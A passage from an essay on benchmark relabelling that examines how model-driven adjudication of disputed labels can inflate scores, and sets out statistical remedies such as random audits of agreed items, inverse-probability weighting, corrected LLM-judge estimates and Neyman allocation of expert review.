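- They argued their case. The adjudicators saw both models' reasons and quoted phrases, along with the old label, before deciding, which invites anchoring.
- They voted. If the adjudicators still disagreed after a discussion, the majority of five labels decided: the old one, the two models' and the adjudicators' own two.
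- Their agreement with the old label settled everything else. Nobody checked the other 194 summaries in QAGS-C, so any mistake that both models shared with the old label counted as a success for both.

The vote favours the models more than it seems to. When the two adjudicators disagree about a yes-or-no label, their votes cancel out, leaving only the old label and the two models. The models' label then wins whenever they agree with each other. The vote can't have decided many items in QAGS-C, though, because the adjudicators agreed on 36 of the 41 disputes before any discussion.

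The reasons and quoted phrases probably mattered more. A model pointed the adjudicator to a particular phrase only when it flagged a summary. The adjudicators also had to record their verdicts by filling in the phrase, so a flag gave them an answer they could copy.

### Recounting the 41 disputes

A model can disagree with an old label by flagging a summary labelled consistent or by clearing one labelled hallucinated. The table gives the adjudicators' rulings on QAGS-C, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

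| Who disagreed with the old label | Disputes | Flags accepted | Clearances accepted | All dissents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 12 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| Both models | 21 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 11 | 15 of 21 |

Under the old labels, GPT was wrong on 33 of the 235 summaries, 12 alone and 21 together with Gemini, for an accuracy of 86.0%. The adjudicators sided with GPT on 16 of those 33. They also sided with Gemini on six summaries where only Gemini had disagreed with the old label, so GPT lost those six. Its net gain was 10 summaries, or 4.25 points. Gemini gained 21 summaries and lost one, for a net gain of 20, or 8.51 points, which raised its accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%.

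### What coin tosses would have done

The FDA's comparison with coin tosses works for benchmarks too. If a model lost L of the disputed items under the old labels and won W of them, and the benchmark has N items, then

average gain from coin tosses = (L − W) / 2N

GPT lost 33 disputes and won 8, so coin tosses would add 12.5 summaries on average, or 5.3 points. Gemini lost 29 and won 12, so they would add 8.5 summaries, or 3.6 points. The worse a model did on the disputes under the old labels, the more it gains from random new ones. (Unlike a single new test, a model here can also lose points, because each model reopens items that the other had got right.)

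| How the 41 disputes are settled | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels kept | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| Coin tosses, on average | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| "Hallucinated" every time | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| The adjudicators' rulings | 90.2% | 96.2% |

GPT gained 4.25 points from adjudication, less than it would have gained if coin flips had decided the disputes, so its gain is no evidence that the old labels were wrong. Gemini's gain is harder to explain by chance, since coin flips would match its answers on 32 or more of the 41 disputes only about twice in 10,000 tries.

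Besides chance, another possible explanation is that the adjudicators favoured one label. They ruled "hallucinated" in 34 of the 41 disputes, and Atasoy and colleagues describe a general tendency to choose that label whenever there was any sign of inconsistency. Giving it to every disputed summary, without reading any of them, would have raised Gemini's score by 6.4 points, because Gemini flagged 27 of those summaries and GPT only 13.

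### What the acceptance rates support

The rulings do allow a comparison between the two models. Whenever GPT and Gemini gave different answers, at least one of them also disagreed with the old label, so the adjudicators saw all 20 such summaries. They sided with Gemini on 17 and with GPT on three. This accounts for the whole six-point gap between the models' final scores, and errors in the agreed items can't change it. But all 20 rulings were "hallucinated", so the size of the gap depends on how readily the adjudicators flagged summaries. If they were too strict, Gemini's lead is partly due to its being too strict as well.

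The evidence against the old labels is weaker in QAGS-C than in SummEval. In QAGS-C, the adjudicators preferred the models' joint answer to the old label on 15 of 21 summaries, and a result that good would occur by chance about one time in 25. In SummEval, they preferred it on 55 of 63, which is far beyond chance. They accepted 56 of the models' 61 hallucination flags there but also 22 of their 39 clearances, so a simple preference for "hallucinated" doesn't explain the result. Some of SummEval's old labels were probably too harsh, because a summary counted as hallucinated if any of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency. The counts don't separate how far the models were right from how far their reasons persuaded the two adjudicators, who read them before deciding.

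The rulings do not establish that Gemini's accuracy is 96.2%, because that figure assumes all 194 agreed labels are correct. If ten of them were wrong, Gemini's accuracy would be 91.9% and GPT's gain would disappear.

The reported SummEval gains also don't match the paper's published counts. The paper reports gains of 2.34 points for GPT and 3.80 for Gemini, and states that these assume the 142 unreviewed disputes would be resolved like the 100 reviewed ones. But GPT gained 38 summaries and Gemini 72 among those 100, which scales to about 5.7 and 10.9 points across all 242 disputes. The reviewed disputes were also the first 100 rather than a random sample, so neither pair of figures is very reliable.

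### Experts who saw neither label

The earlier study *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) removed two of the four routes. It took 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a collection of older datasets converted to yes-or-no labels. Atasoy and colleagues' versions of QAGS-C and SummEval also came from TRUE. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 answered each question under four wordings, and the team averaged their probabilities into one answer. Two of the authors then judged the items where this answer differed from the old label, without seeing either, and the models had no vote.

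The experts agreed on 75.7% of items when working separately and on 93.2% after discussion. Most changes of mind (69.3%) were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because the other expert had found a contradiction that the first had missed. So people also lean towards "inconsistent" when they review such texts without suggestions, and part of the lean in Atasoy and colleagues' rulings may reflect real errors that are easy to overlook.

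| Dataset | Items on which the models disputed the label | Labels the experts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Across all four datasets, relabelling overturned about 84 of the 182 disputed labels, or 46%. The models' combined accuracy rose from about 72% to 85%. Settling each dispute by coin toss would have raised it to 86%, so the increase is again not evidence that the new labels are more accurate.

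The better evidence is that the experts overturned labels more often when the models were more confident that the labels were wrong, and overturned over two thirds of them when the models were more than 95% sure. Random rulings would have overturned about half at every level of confidence. The experts didn't know the models' answers or confidence, so this pattern would be very unlikely unless many of the labels really were wrong.

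Nahum and colleagues reopened only the items that GPT-4 and PaLM2 disputed, and this may have distorted the ranking of other models. They scored nine models on the old and new labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained on the old labels, fell from 76% to 73% and dropped from second place to eighth. The paper's explanation, that DeBERTa had learned the annotators' mistakes, is plausible. But if DeBERTa was right on an item where GPT-4 and PaLM2 shared the old label's mistake, nobody rechecked the label, and DeBERTa still counted as wrong. GPT-4o, which had no part in the selection, gained nearly as much as GPT-4, so a model can benefit just by resembling the models that chose the items.

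### Hiding everything and adding controls

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) went further in hiding the models' part. It compared JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text, with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra on 990 items from three benchmarks. The team set aside the 163 items that at least one of the two had got wrong according to the benchmark labels, and mixed in 20 controls on which both had matched the label. A team member judged all 183 without seeing the labels, the models' answers or which items were controls. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, the program also shuffled the responses. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators had to choose between two labels, but this annotator could also answer that both were acceptable, that neither was, or that the question had no clear answer. Of the 183 final labels, 36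 were undecided in one of these ways.

The team's main outcome, named in advance, was the difference between the two judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard problems in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Reviewing the disputes is enough to measure that difference, provided the reviewer is reliable.

| Benchmark | Items | JEV's accuracy minus GPT-6's, benchmark labels | The same after blind review |
|---|---|---|---|
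| RewardBench (general preference) | 400 | −1.3 points | −3.0 points |
| JudgeBench (hard problems) | 350 | −14.6 | −16.0 |
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 240 | +0.8 | −2.5 |

The cheap service was slightly ahead on HaluEval under the benchmark labels, but the order reversed after review, mostly because of bad labels. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 answers, and a blind reviewer agreed with the judges on 24. Of these, 23 had been labelled "hallucinated" although the supplied evidence supported them. The reviewer's agreement is much stronger evidence of label errors than any rise in a score.

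With the corrected labels, JEV's accuracy on HaluEval rises from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. Li and colleagues rightly call these figures "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy". They show how much the score depends on the disputed labels, but 204 of the 240 labels were agreed items, and the review checked only six of those, as controls. It confirmed all six, which would not be very surprising even if more than a third of the agreed labels were wrong.

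Models also had a small influence on this review. The plan called for a second human reviewer, but the team used Claude Fable 5.1 instead and recorded the change. If the model's label differed from the annotator's, one of the authors decided. Otherwise, the annotator's label stood. This mattered little on HaluEval, where the model and annotator differed on three of 42 items. On RewardBench they differed on 21 of 50, and the rulings there are much less well supported.

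### Doctors and fact-checkers

All these teams treated the adjudicated label as the best available answer. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested that assumption by sending the same disputes to two kinds of adjudicator. They used 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, split into short sections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked the sections that contained errors, as did GPT-5. Of 2,161 sections that made some factual claim, 834 went to adjudication, nearly all because the people disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

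Each of the 834 went to a general practitioner, who answered from professional knowledge, and to a fact-checker, who had to find a published source. Both judged the section first, then saw the comments of whoever had reported an error, without being told whether a person or GPT-5 had written them.

The comments could help the doctor find errors. One section stated that both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis can cause greasy stools. The doctor saw nothing wrong with this until reading GPT-5's comment that colitis usually doesn't. The doctor then marked a major error and explained that colitis affects the bowel far below where the body absorbs fat.

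Over the whole set, the doctors found errors in 65% of sections before reading the comments and 85% afterwards. The 85% is probably too high, because doctors gave a new verdict only if they had not yet found an error, and they were instructed to assume that the comments were correct. The 65% is a fairer measure of what the doctors found by themselves, although they knew that an earlier reviewer had seen a problem with each section.

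Doctors and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of sections. Two doctors who judged the same section agreed 81% of the time, but they called almost everything an error, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.05. The choice of adjudicator changes a model's score. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors in the doctors' version of the reference and 80% of those in the fact-checkers' version.

Cecil and Freedman also measured how much a model gains by helping to choose the items. They ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same instructions and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, then scored the new runs against the finished reference. Precision is the share of a model's flags that the reference confirms, and recall is the share of the reference's errors that the model flags.

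| Run | Precision, doctors' labels | Recall, doctors' labels | Precision, fact-checkers' labels | Recall, fact-checkers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the run that sent sections to review | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, new runs (median) | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs (median) | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

The first two rows use the same model and instructions. The only systematic difference is that adjudicators had reviewed the first run's flags. When a new run flags a section that nobody reviewed, the reference counts the flag as a false alarm, even if it is correct. The precision gap therefore comes more from understating the new runs' precision than from overstating the first run's. The first run also has an advantage in recall, because the reference includes errors that only that run had found. For these reasons alone, a new model is likely to score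 several points lower than one that helped build the reference. This may partly explain Gemini's lower recall.

The same method can also show that the model is wrong. Cecil and Freedman sent doctors 124 disputed sections from MedExpert, another set of chatbot answers with error labels. Of 65 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged, the doctors confirmed errors in 51. Of 59 that only the published labels marked as errors, they confirmed 32 and found no error in the other 27. The doctors applied a broader notion of error than MedExpert's own annotators, so these counts don't measure mistakes under MedExpert's rules. They do show why both kinds of disagreement need review, since a team that sent out only GPT-5's extra flags would have missed the 27 labels the doctors rejected.

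### A model adjudicates first

People ruled on the disputes in the studies above, but in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* a model made most of the rulings. The reference labels are facts from 23 clinical trial plans, such as doses, visit schedules and safety rules. A human annotator, GPT-4o and Claude 3 each extracted these facts. GPT-5 then read the plan and the three versions, which were in random order with their sources hidden, and picked one or wrote a new one. It also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

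Two human experts reviewed the 40 rulings with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also confirmed all 24 rulings in a random sample of the rest. The study concludes that its reference is about as accurate as one made by two people working independently. These results don't establish that, because finding no errors in 24 rulings is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The experts also confirmed or rejected GPT-5's rulings without first making their own, so they may have missed some mistakes.

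The models supplied two of the three versions for this reference and made the ruling, and GPT-5's confidence was used to choose which rulings most needed a person. GPT-4o was also one of the systems tested against the finished reference, and it scored every system's output. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since GPT-4o working alone scored 62.6% and the best system, which used newer Claude models, scored 87.8%.

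The style of the reference is a more likely source of bias. The reference usually contains more detail than a human annotator would write down, and the study suggests this as one reason trial coordinators scored low in a separate experiment. They scored higher with AI assistance, and some of that gap may exist because the reference resembles a model's output more than a person's. The study acknowledges that its method may inherit the models' biases.

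Even so, the 24 randomly chosen cases are the most useful part of the design, because they are the only check on GPT-5's high-confidence rulings.

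## Checking a sample of the agreed items and correcting the estimates

Any project that routes items by disagreement or confidence can add a random check like the one on GPT-5's rulings. If the team also records how it chose the items, it can use the results to correct its published figures.

### What 300 checks can establish

Suppose a person and a model agree on 9,000 of 10,000 items. The expert settles the 1,000 disputes, then labels a random 300 of the agreed items and finds that 6 have the wrong label. Each audited item stands for 30, so about 180 agreed items are wrong. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate, is

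9,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 300) ≈ 73

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 65 to 390 wrong items. Halving the standard error would take four times as many checks.

If the expert had found no errors, the estimate would be zero, but the true number could be higher. The rule of three, a rule of thumb, puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n checks with no errors. Here that would be 1%, or 90 items.

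The audit corrects only the six wrong labels it found. About 174 others remain in the data, and the team doesn't know which ones they are.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran such an audit on a real pipeline. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which AI agents try to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Ding and Wu asked whether each task's description, patch and program versions matched the crash it was built from. Two runs of one model, with the same instructions, agreed on 1,400 tasks. Experts settled the other 107 and rejected both labels in four of them. Reviewers who could not see the labels then checked 90 of the agreed tasks:

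| Label from both runs | Tasks | Checked | Found wrong | Tasks each check stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,134 | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| "Fixed" version still has a fault that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 | 6 |
| Three other kinds of inconsistency | 117 | 25 | 0 | about 5 |

Two errors in 90 is 2.2%, but the sample deliberately over-represents the inconsistent tasks. Weighted by the last column, the two errors represent about 12 tasks, or 0.85% of the 1,400. Ding and Wu are right not to treat that figure as an upper limit, because a single error among the 40 checks in the top row would have raised the estimate from 12 tasks to 40. By the rule of three, as many as 7.5% of that group, or 85 tasks, could have problems that both runs missed, compared with the 338 inconsistent tasks found in the whole audit.

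An audit has to compare the expert's label with the label the coders agreed on. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find mistakes in reasoning about audio, had two people spot-check 200 random examples on which two models had agreed. The two people agreed with each other on more than 95% of error positions, and the paper takes this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. But two people can also agree that the models are wrong, so the figure is better evidence that the examples were clear.

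A team can review doubtful items and audit at random in the same pass if it keeps the two groups separate when calculating error rates. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) did this with 1,167 records that an AI agent had labelled. Auditors reviewed a random sample of 293 records and all 35 low-confidence records, ten of which were already in the random sample. The study used only the random sample to judge the 849 records that nobody had reviewed. The resulting estimate is slightly pessimistic because the random sample includes ten low-confidence records and the unreviewed group has none.

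### Weighting each item by its chance of review

The general method gives every item a known chance of expert review, which must be above zero, and weights each reviewed item by the inverse of that chance. To estimate the share of items that deserve a "yes", write 1 for yes and 0 for no:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [ mᵢ + (hᵢ − mᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

N is the number of items, mᵢ is the label item i has without the expert, and hᵢ is the expert's label for it. πᵢ is the probability that the expert reviews item i, and ξᵢ is 1 if the expert reviewed it and 0 if not.

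The estimate is unbiased because ξᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ, so ξᵢ/πᵢ averages exactly 1 over repeated draws. The expression in brackets therefore averages hᵢ, however bad mᵢ is. Poor first labels make the estimate noisier but not biased.

Suppose the 10,000 items are comments that may be abusive. The expert marks 400 of the 1,000 disputed comments as abusive, and the first coders both labelled 1,500 of the agreed comments abusive. Without a correction, the estimated share of abusive comments is 19.0%. The audit found six errors, of which five were abusive comments labelled harmless and one was a harmless comment labelled abusive. That is a net change of four comments. Each audited comment represents 30 agreed ones, so the correction adds 120 abusive comments, for a total of 2,020, or 20.2%, give or take 1.4 points. A plain random sample with the same 1,300 expert labels would have had a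 margin of about two points.

If a pipeline sends experts only the disagreements, every agreed item has a selection probability πᵢ of zero, and no weighting can correct for that. Weighting fails just as badly when the probabilities are unknown, as when the expert audits whichever agreed items look odd. Very small probabilities are allowed but make the estimate erratic, because one error found in an item with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection counts as a thousand errors. The chlamydia design that retested 200 samples from each of four groups is a special case of this method.

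### Choosing the items from the model's confidence

The chance of review can also differ from item to item. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their version confidence-driven inference. It has four steps:

1. A model labels every text and states its confidence in each label.
2. People label some of the texts, and a small program learns from them how large the model's error tends to be at each level of confidence.
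3. Each further text gets a chance of review proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, scaled to fit the budget. The program relearns the pattern after each batch.
4. The team calculates the estimate with the formula above, except that it multiplies mᵢ by a weight λ between 0 and 1. The data determine λ, and at 0 the model's labels drop out.

Gligorić and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on three collections that people had already labelled, revealing a human label only when the method selected that item. They estimated five quantities. Two were how much hedging and words such as "we" each affect whether a request sounds polite. Another was whether headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" are more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern. The other two were the shares of news articles that lean left and right.

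The table shows results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means that the 500 labels were as useful as 650 would be without the model. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval calculated from the model's labels alone contained the true value.

| Quantity | Gain, review guided by confidence | Gain, review at random | Model alone: intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging and politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
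| "We" and politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Headlines on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The method needed between about 250 and 750 human labels, depending on the task, to match 1,000 human labels used alone. The headline task gives the strongest reason to correct the estimates. GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task than on the others (kappa 0.57), yet its labels alone led to the opposite conclusion about which headlines express concern.

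The method comes from active statistical inference, in which Zrnic and Candès showed that an item's optimal chance of review rises with the model's expected error on it. Active inference refines prediction-powered inference, which selects items for human labeling uniformly at random. Design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues, applies a similar correction when researchers use automatic labels as variables in a regression. The random-review column shows the version of this correction that Gligorić and colleagues tested, with λ fixed at 1, so the model's labels could make the estimates worse. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that a regression can become more precise if the team keeps the model's probability for every label instead of only its top choice.

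All these methods produce a sound estimate for the whole collection, but they leave most individual labels as the model assigned them. A team that needs every label to be correct still needs adjudication.

### When human labels alone do better

Gligorić and colleagues write that tuning λ ensures the model's labels can never make the estimate worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this holds only with plenty of human labels. The team has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and if the model is nearly useless, the error in λ costs more than the model contributes. For data that follow a bell curve, the correction helps only if the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones is above

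1 / √(n − 2)

where n is the number of human labels. The bar is 0.24 with 20 labels, 0.14 with 50 and 0.06 with 300. It is somewhat higher if the team estimates λ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other, which Mani and colleagues recommend for honest confidence intervals. In a test on protein structures, the model's predictions correlated 0.81 with the measurements. With 20 labels, intervals that reused the same labels for both jobs contained the true value only 87% of the time.

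Any loss from the correction is small. With a worthless model and 20 labels, the variance (the square of the standard error) rises by about 5%, or 11% with the split. A project that audits several hundred items has little reason to worry about this. A more common problem is that the gain is too small to matter. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the standard correction was only marginally better than using human labels alone where the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

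Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turned this into a planning rule for model judges, which are models that grade other systems' answers. If ρ is the correlation between judge and human, then

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With 300 human labels among 9,000 items, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 370 human labels if ρ² is 0.2, and 710 if it is 0.6. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge becomes worth using at a ρ² of about 0.4, and Arawjo advises dropping one below 0.2. The simulations are also evidence against the common practice of reporting high agreement with people and then running statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. On rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A judge that slightly favours long answers can agree with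 people on nearly every item and still bias every comparison in the same direction.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical testing. If the judge passes a share p of the answers, and its sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled answers are q₁ and q₀, then

true share correct = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

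If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of a system's answers, the system is right only 50% of the time.

This correction beats human labelling alone only if the model judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the same number of human labels directly on test items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are right. At 90%, the correction wins only if the true share of right answers is between about 17% and 83%. None of their seven judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

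### Setting the cut-off so that total error stays low

The methods above correct an estimate after labelling. Other methods set the routing cut-off so that the finished labels meet a chosen error target.

In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) start from a dataset in which a model has labelled every item and given each label an uncertainty score. An expert labels a small random sample drawn from the whole range of scores. For each possible cut-off score, the researchers calculate an upper confidence limit on the number of wrong model labels below it, as a share of the entire dataset. They then raise the cut-off until that limit reaches the target, say 5%. The expert labels everything above the cut-off, and items below it keep the model's labels. With 95% probability, no more than 5% of the final labels differ from what the expert would have given.

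This is a guarantee because it uses an upper limit on the error rate instead of the best estimate. In the audit that found six errors in 300 items, the best estimate is 2%, but a team that wants 95% certainty can only promise that fewer than about 4% of the agreed items are wrong.

The table compares the guaranteed method with a fixed cut-off at an uncertainty of 10%. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and an older vision model labelled the images. For the guaranteed method, the table shows the error that 95% of runs stayed below.

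| Task | Expert labels saved | Wrong labels | Saved with fixed cut-off | Wrong with fixed cut-off | Wrong if the model labels everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of articles | 14% | 4.1% | 18% | 3.0% | 38% |
| Headlines on global warming | 28% | 4.6% | 63% | 10.1% | 25% |
| Misinformation | 18% | 3.8% | 50% | 7.1% | 19% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 60% | 4.7% | 60% | 3.2% | 22% |

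The fixed cut-off missed the 5% target on two of the four tasks, and the team could not have detected this from the model's output. The guaranteed savings on text are modest, but sending each article to whichever of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely to be right raised the first of these savings from 14% to 42%.

The 5% guarantee covers the whole dataset, and most of the labels in it come from the expert and count as correct. If 4.1% of all labels are wrong and the model supplied only 14% of the dataset's labels, up to about 30% of the model's labels may be wrong. A researcher who later studies only the articles that the model labelled could therefore have an error rate far above 5%.

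In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) control the error among the model's own labels instead. They take 500 human-labelled examples, start from a very high confidence cut-off and lower it until the upper limit on the model's error rate reaches the target. Items below the cut-off go to a stronger model with its own cut-off. If no model is confident enough, the item gets no label, and a project would have to send it to a person.

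On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the three models kept 56% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials, just above the 90% of trials that Jung and colleagues had asked for. When they set GPT-4's cut-off at the point where the 500 examples merely appeared to meet the target, GPT-4 kept about as many items but met the target in only 48% of trials. A team that picks a cut-off by eye from a validation set runs roughly the same risk of missing its target.

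*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two cut-offs to divide items among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person, with a similar guarantee. This cut annotation costs by 79% on common benchmarks.

### When the data shift or the expert errs

These guarantees hold for the material that supplied the expert labels. Candès and colleagues draw their sample from the dataset they are labelling, so the guarantee may fail only if the team keeps the old cut-off for next year's data or an updated model. Jung and colleagues need their 500 examples to resemble the new items. They tested a mild shift by setting cut-offs on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. Gligorić and colleagues warn that language can drift too, so a link between certain words and politeness may not last.

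Corrected judge scores can fail in the same way. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes exactly 75% of answers when 75% are right, because its two kinds of error cancel. A team that checked the judge on such answers would find no bias. If it then tested a system that is right 50% of the time, prediction-powered inference would add a correction of zero and report 60%. The formula that Lee and colleagues use would give 50%, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can be noisier. Their estimate also fails if the human labels come only from adjudicated disagreements, like those in the IFRS project.

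Every method in this section assumes that the expert's label is correct, and an audit's estimate is very sensitive to expert errors. Suppose 2% of the agreed labels are wrong and the expert mislabels 5% of items at random. Among 300 audited yes-or-no items, the expert will reject about 20 agreed labels, of which only about six are wrong. The audit would then estimate about 610 wrong labels among all the agreed items, when the true number is 180.

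Rechecking the labels that the expert rejected solves most of this problem. If the recheck is always right, it clears the 15 or so false alarms and brings the estimate down to about 170. That estimate is still a little low, because nobody rechecks the wrong labels that the expert accepted. Discrepant analysis has the same flaw on a much larger scale. Ding and Wu had two reviewers judge each of the 90 tasks independently and re-examined every task on which a review contradicted the agreed label.

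The opposite risk is that an expert who knows the coders agreed on an item may accept their label without checking it carefully. Shuffling the audit items in with the disputed ones and hiding all earlier labels removes that cue.

### Dividing expert hours between disputed and agreed items

The number of hours to give the audit depends on the project's goal. If the goal is to improve the labels, the expert should work on the disputes. If the model is wrong on half of the disputed items and 2% of the agreed items, an hour on disputes corrects 25 times as many of the model's labels as an hour on agreed items.

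If the goal is instead to measure how often the model is wrong, most of the expert labels should go to the agreed items. Neyman allocation gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. This product is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 for the disputes and 9,000 × 0.14 = 1,260 for the agreed items. Of 600 expert labels, about 430 should go to the agreed items because there are so many of them, even though each is far less likely to be wrong. The exact split matters little, since the best one gives a standard error of about 72 items and 300 labels for each group gives about 78.

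A project that wants both a precise estimate and fewer wrong labels can adjudicate every dispute and budget for the audit separately. Adding 300 audit labels to the original 300 would lower the standard error from 73 to about 51. If the team instead got those 300 labels by adjudicating 300 fewer disputes, it would leave about 150 more wrong labels in the data.

Recent work on this kind of allocation groups items by a model's score or uncertainty, but the same arithmetic applies when items are grouped by whether coders agreed. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has a small model answer each question ten times, groups questions by how much the answers vary, and assigns more labels to the groups with the most variation. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) extends the same rule from groups to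 single items.

All of these allocation methods depend on a guess about the variation before the labels are collected, and a bad guess does the most harm in a group that appears to have few errors. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which allocation based on a small pilot did worse than an even split. A small pilot of agreed items would often miss the errors. If 2% of the items are wrong, a pilot of 30 finds no errors more than half the time. A team that relied on that result would estimate the variation as zero and spend all its remaining hours on the disputes, leaving 180 wrong labels among the agreed items.

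*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports a version of this on real data. It helped to move labels away from groups in which human judgements never varied, but on another system this left too few labels in a group that still held much of the uncertainty. The study sets a minimum of two labels per group, which is enough to calculate a variance but far too few to detect rare shared errors. *TS-Neyman* (2026) handles the problem by drawing each group's variation at random from the values that the labels so far leave plausible, so a group with few labels keeps getting some until there is good evidence that it is uniform. For agreed items, a simpler safeguard is to decide in advance what error rate would be unacceptable and audit enough items to rule it out. This takes about 300 error-free checks for a rate of 1% and about 600 for 0.5%.
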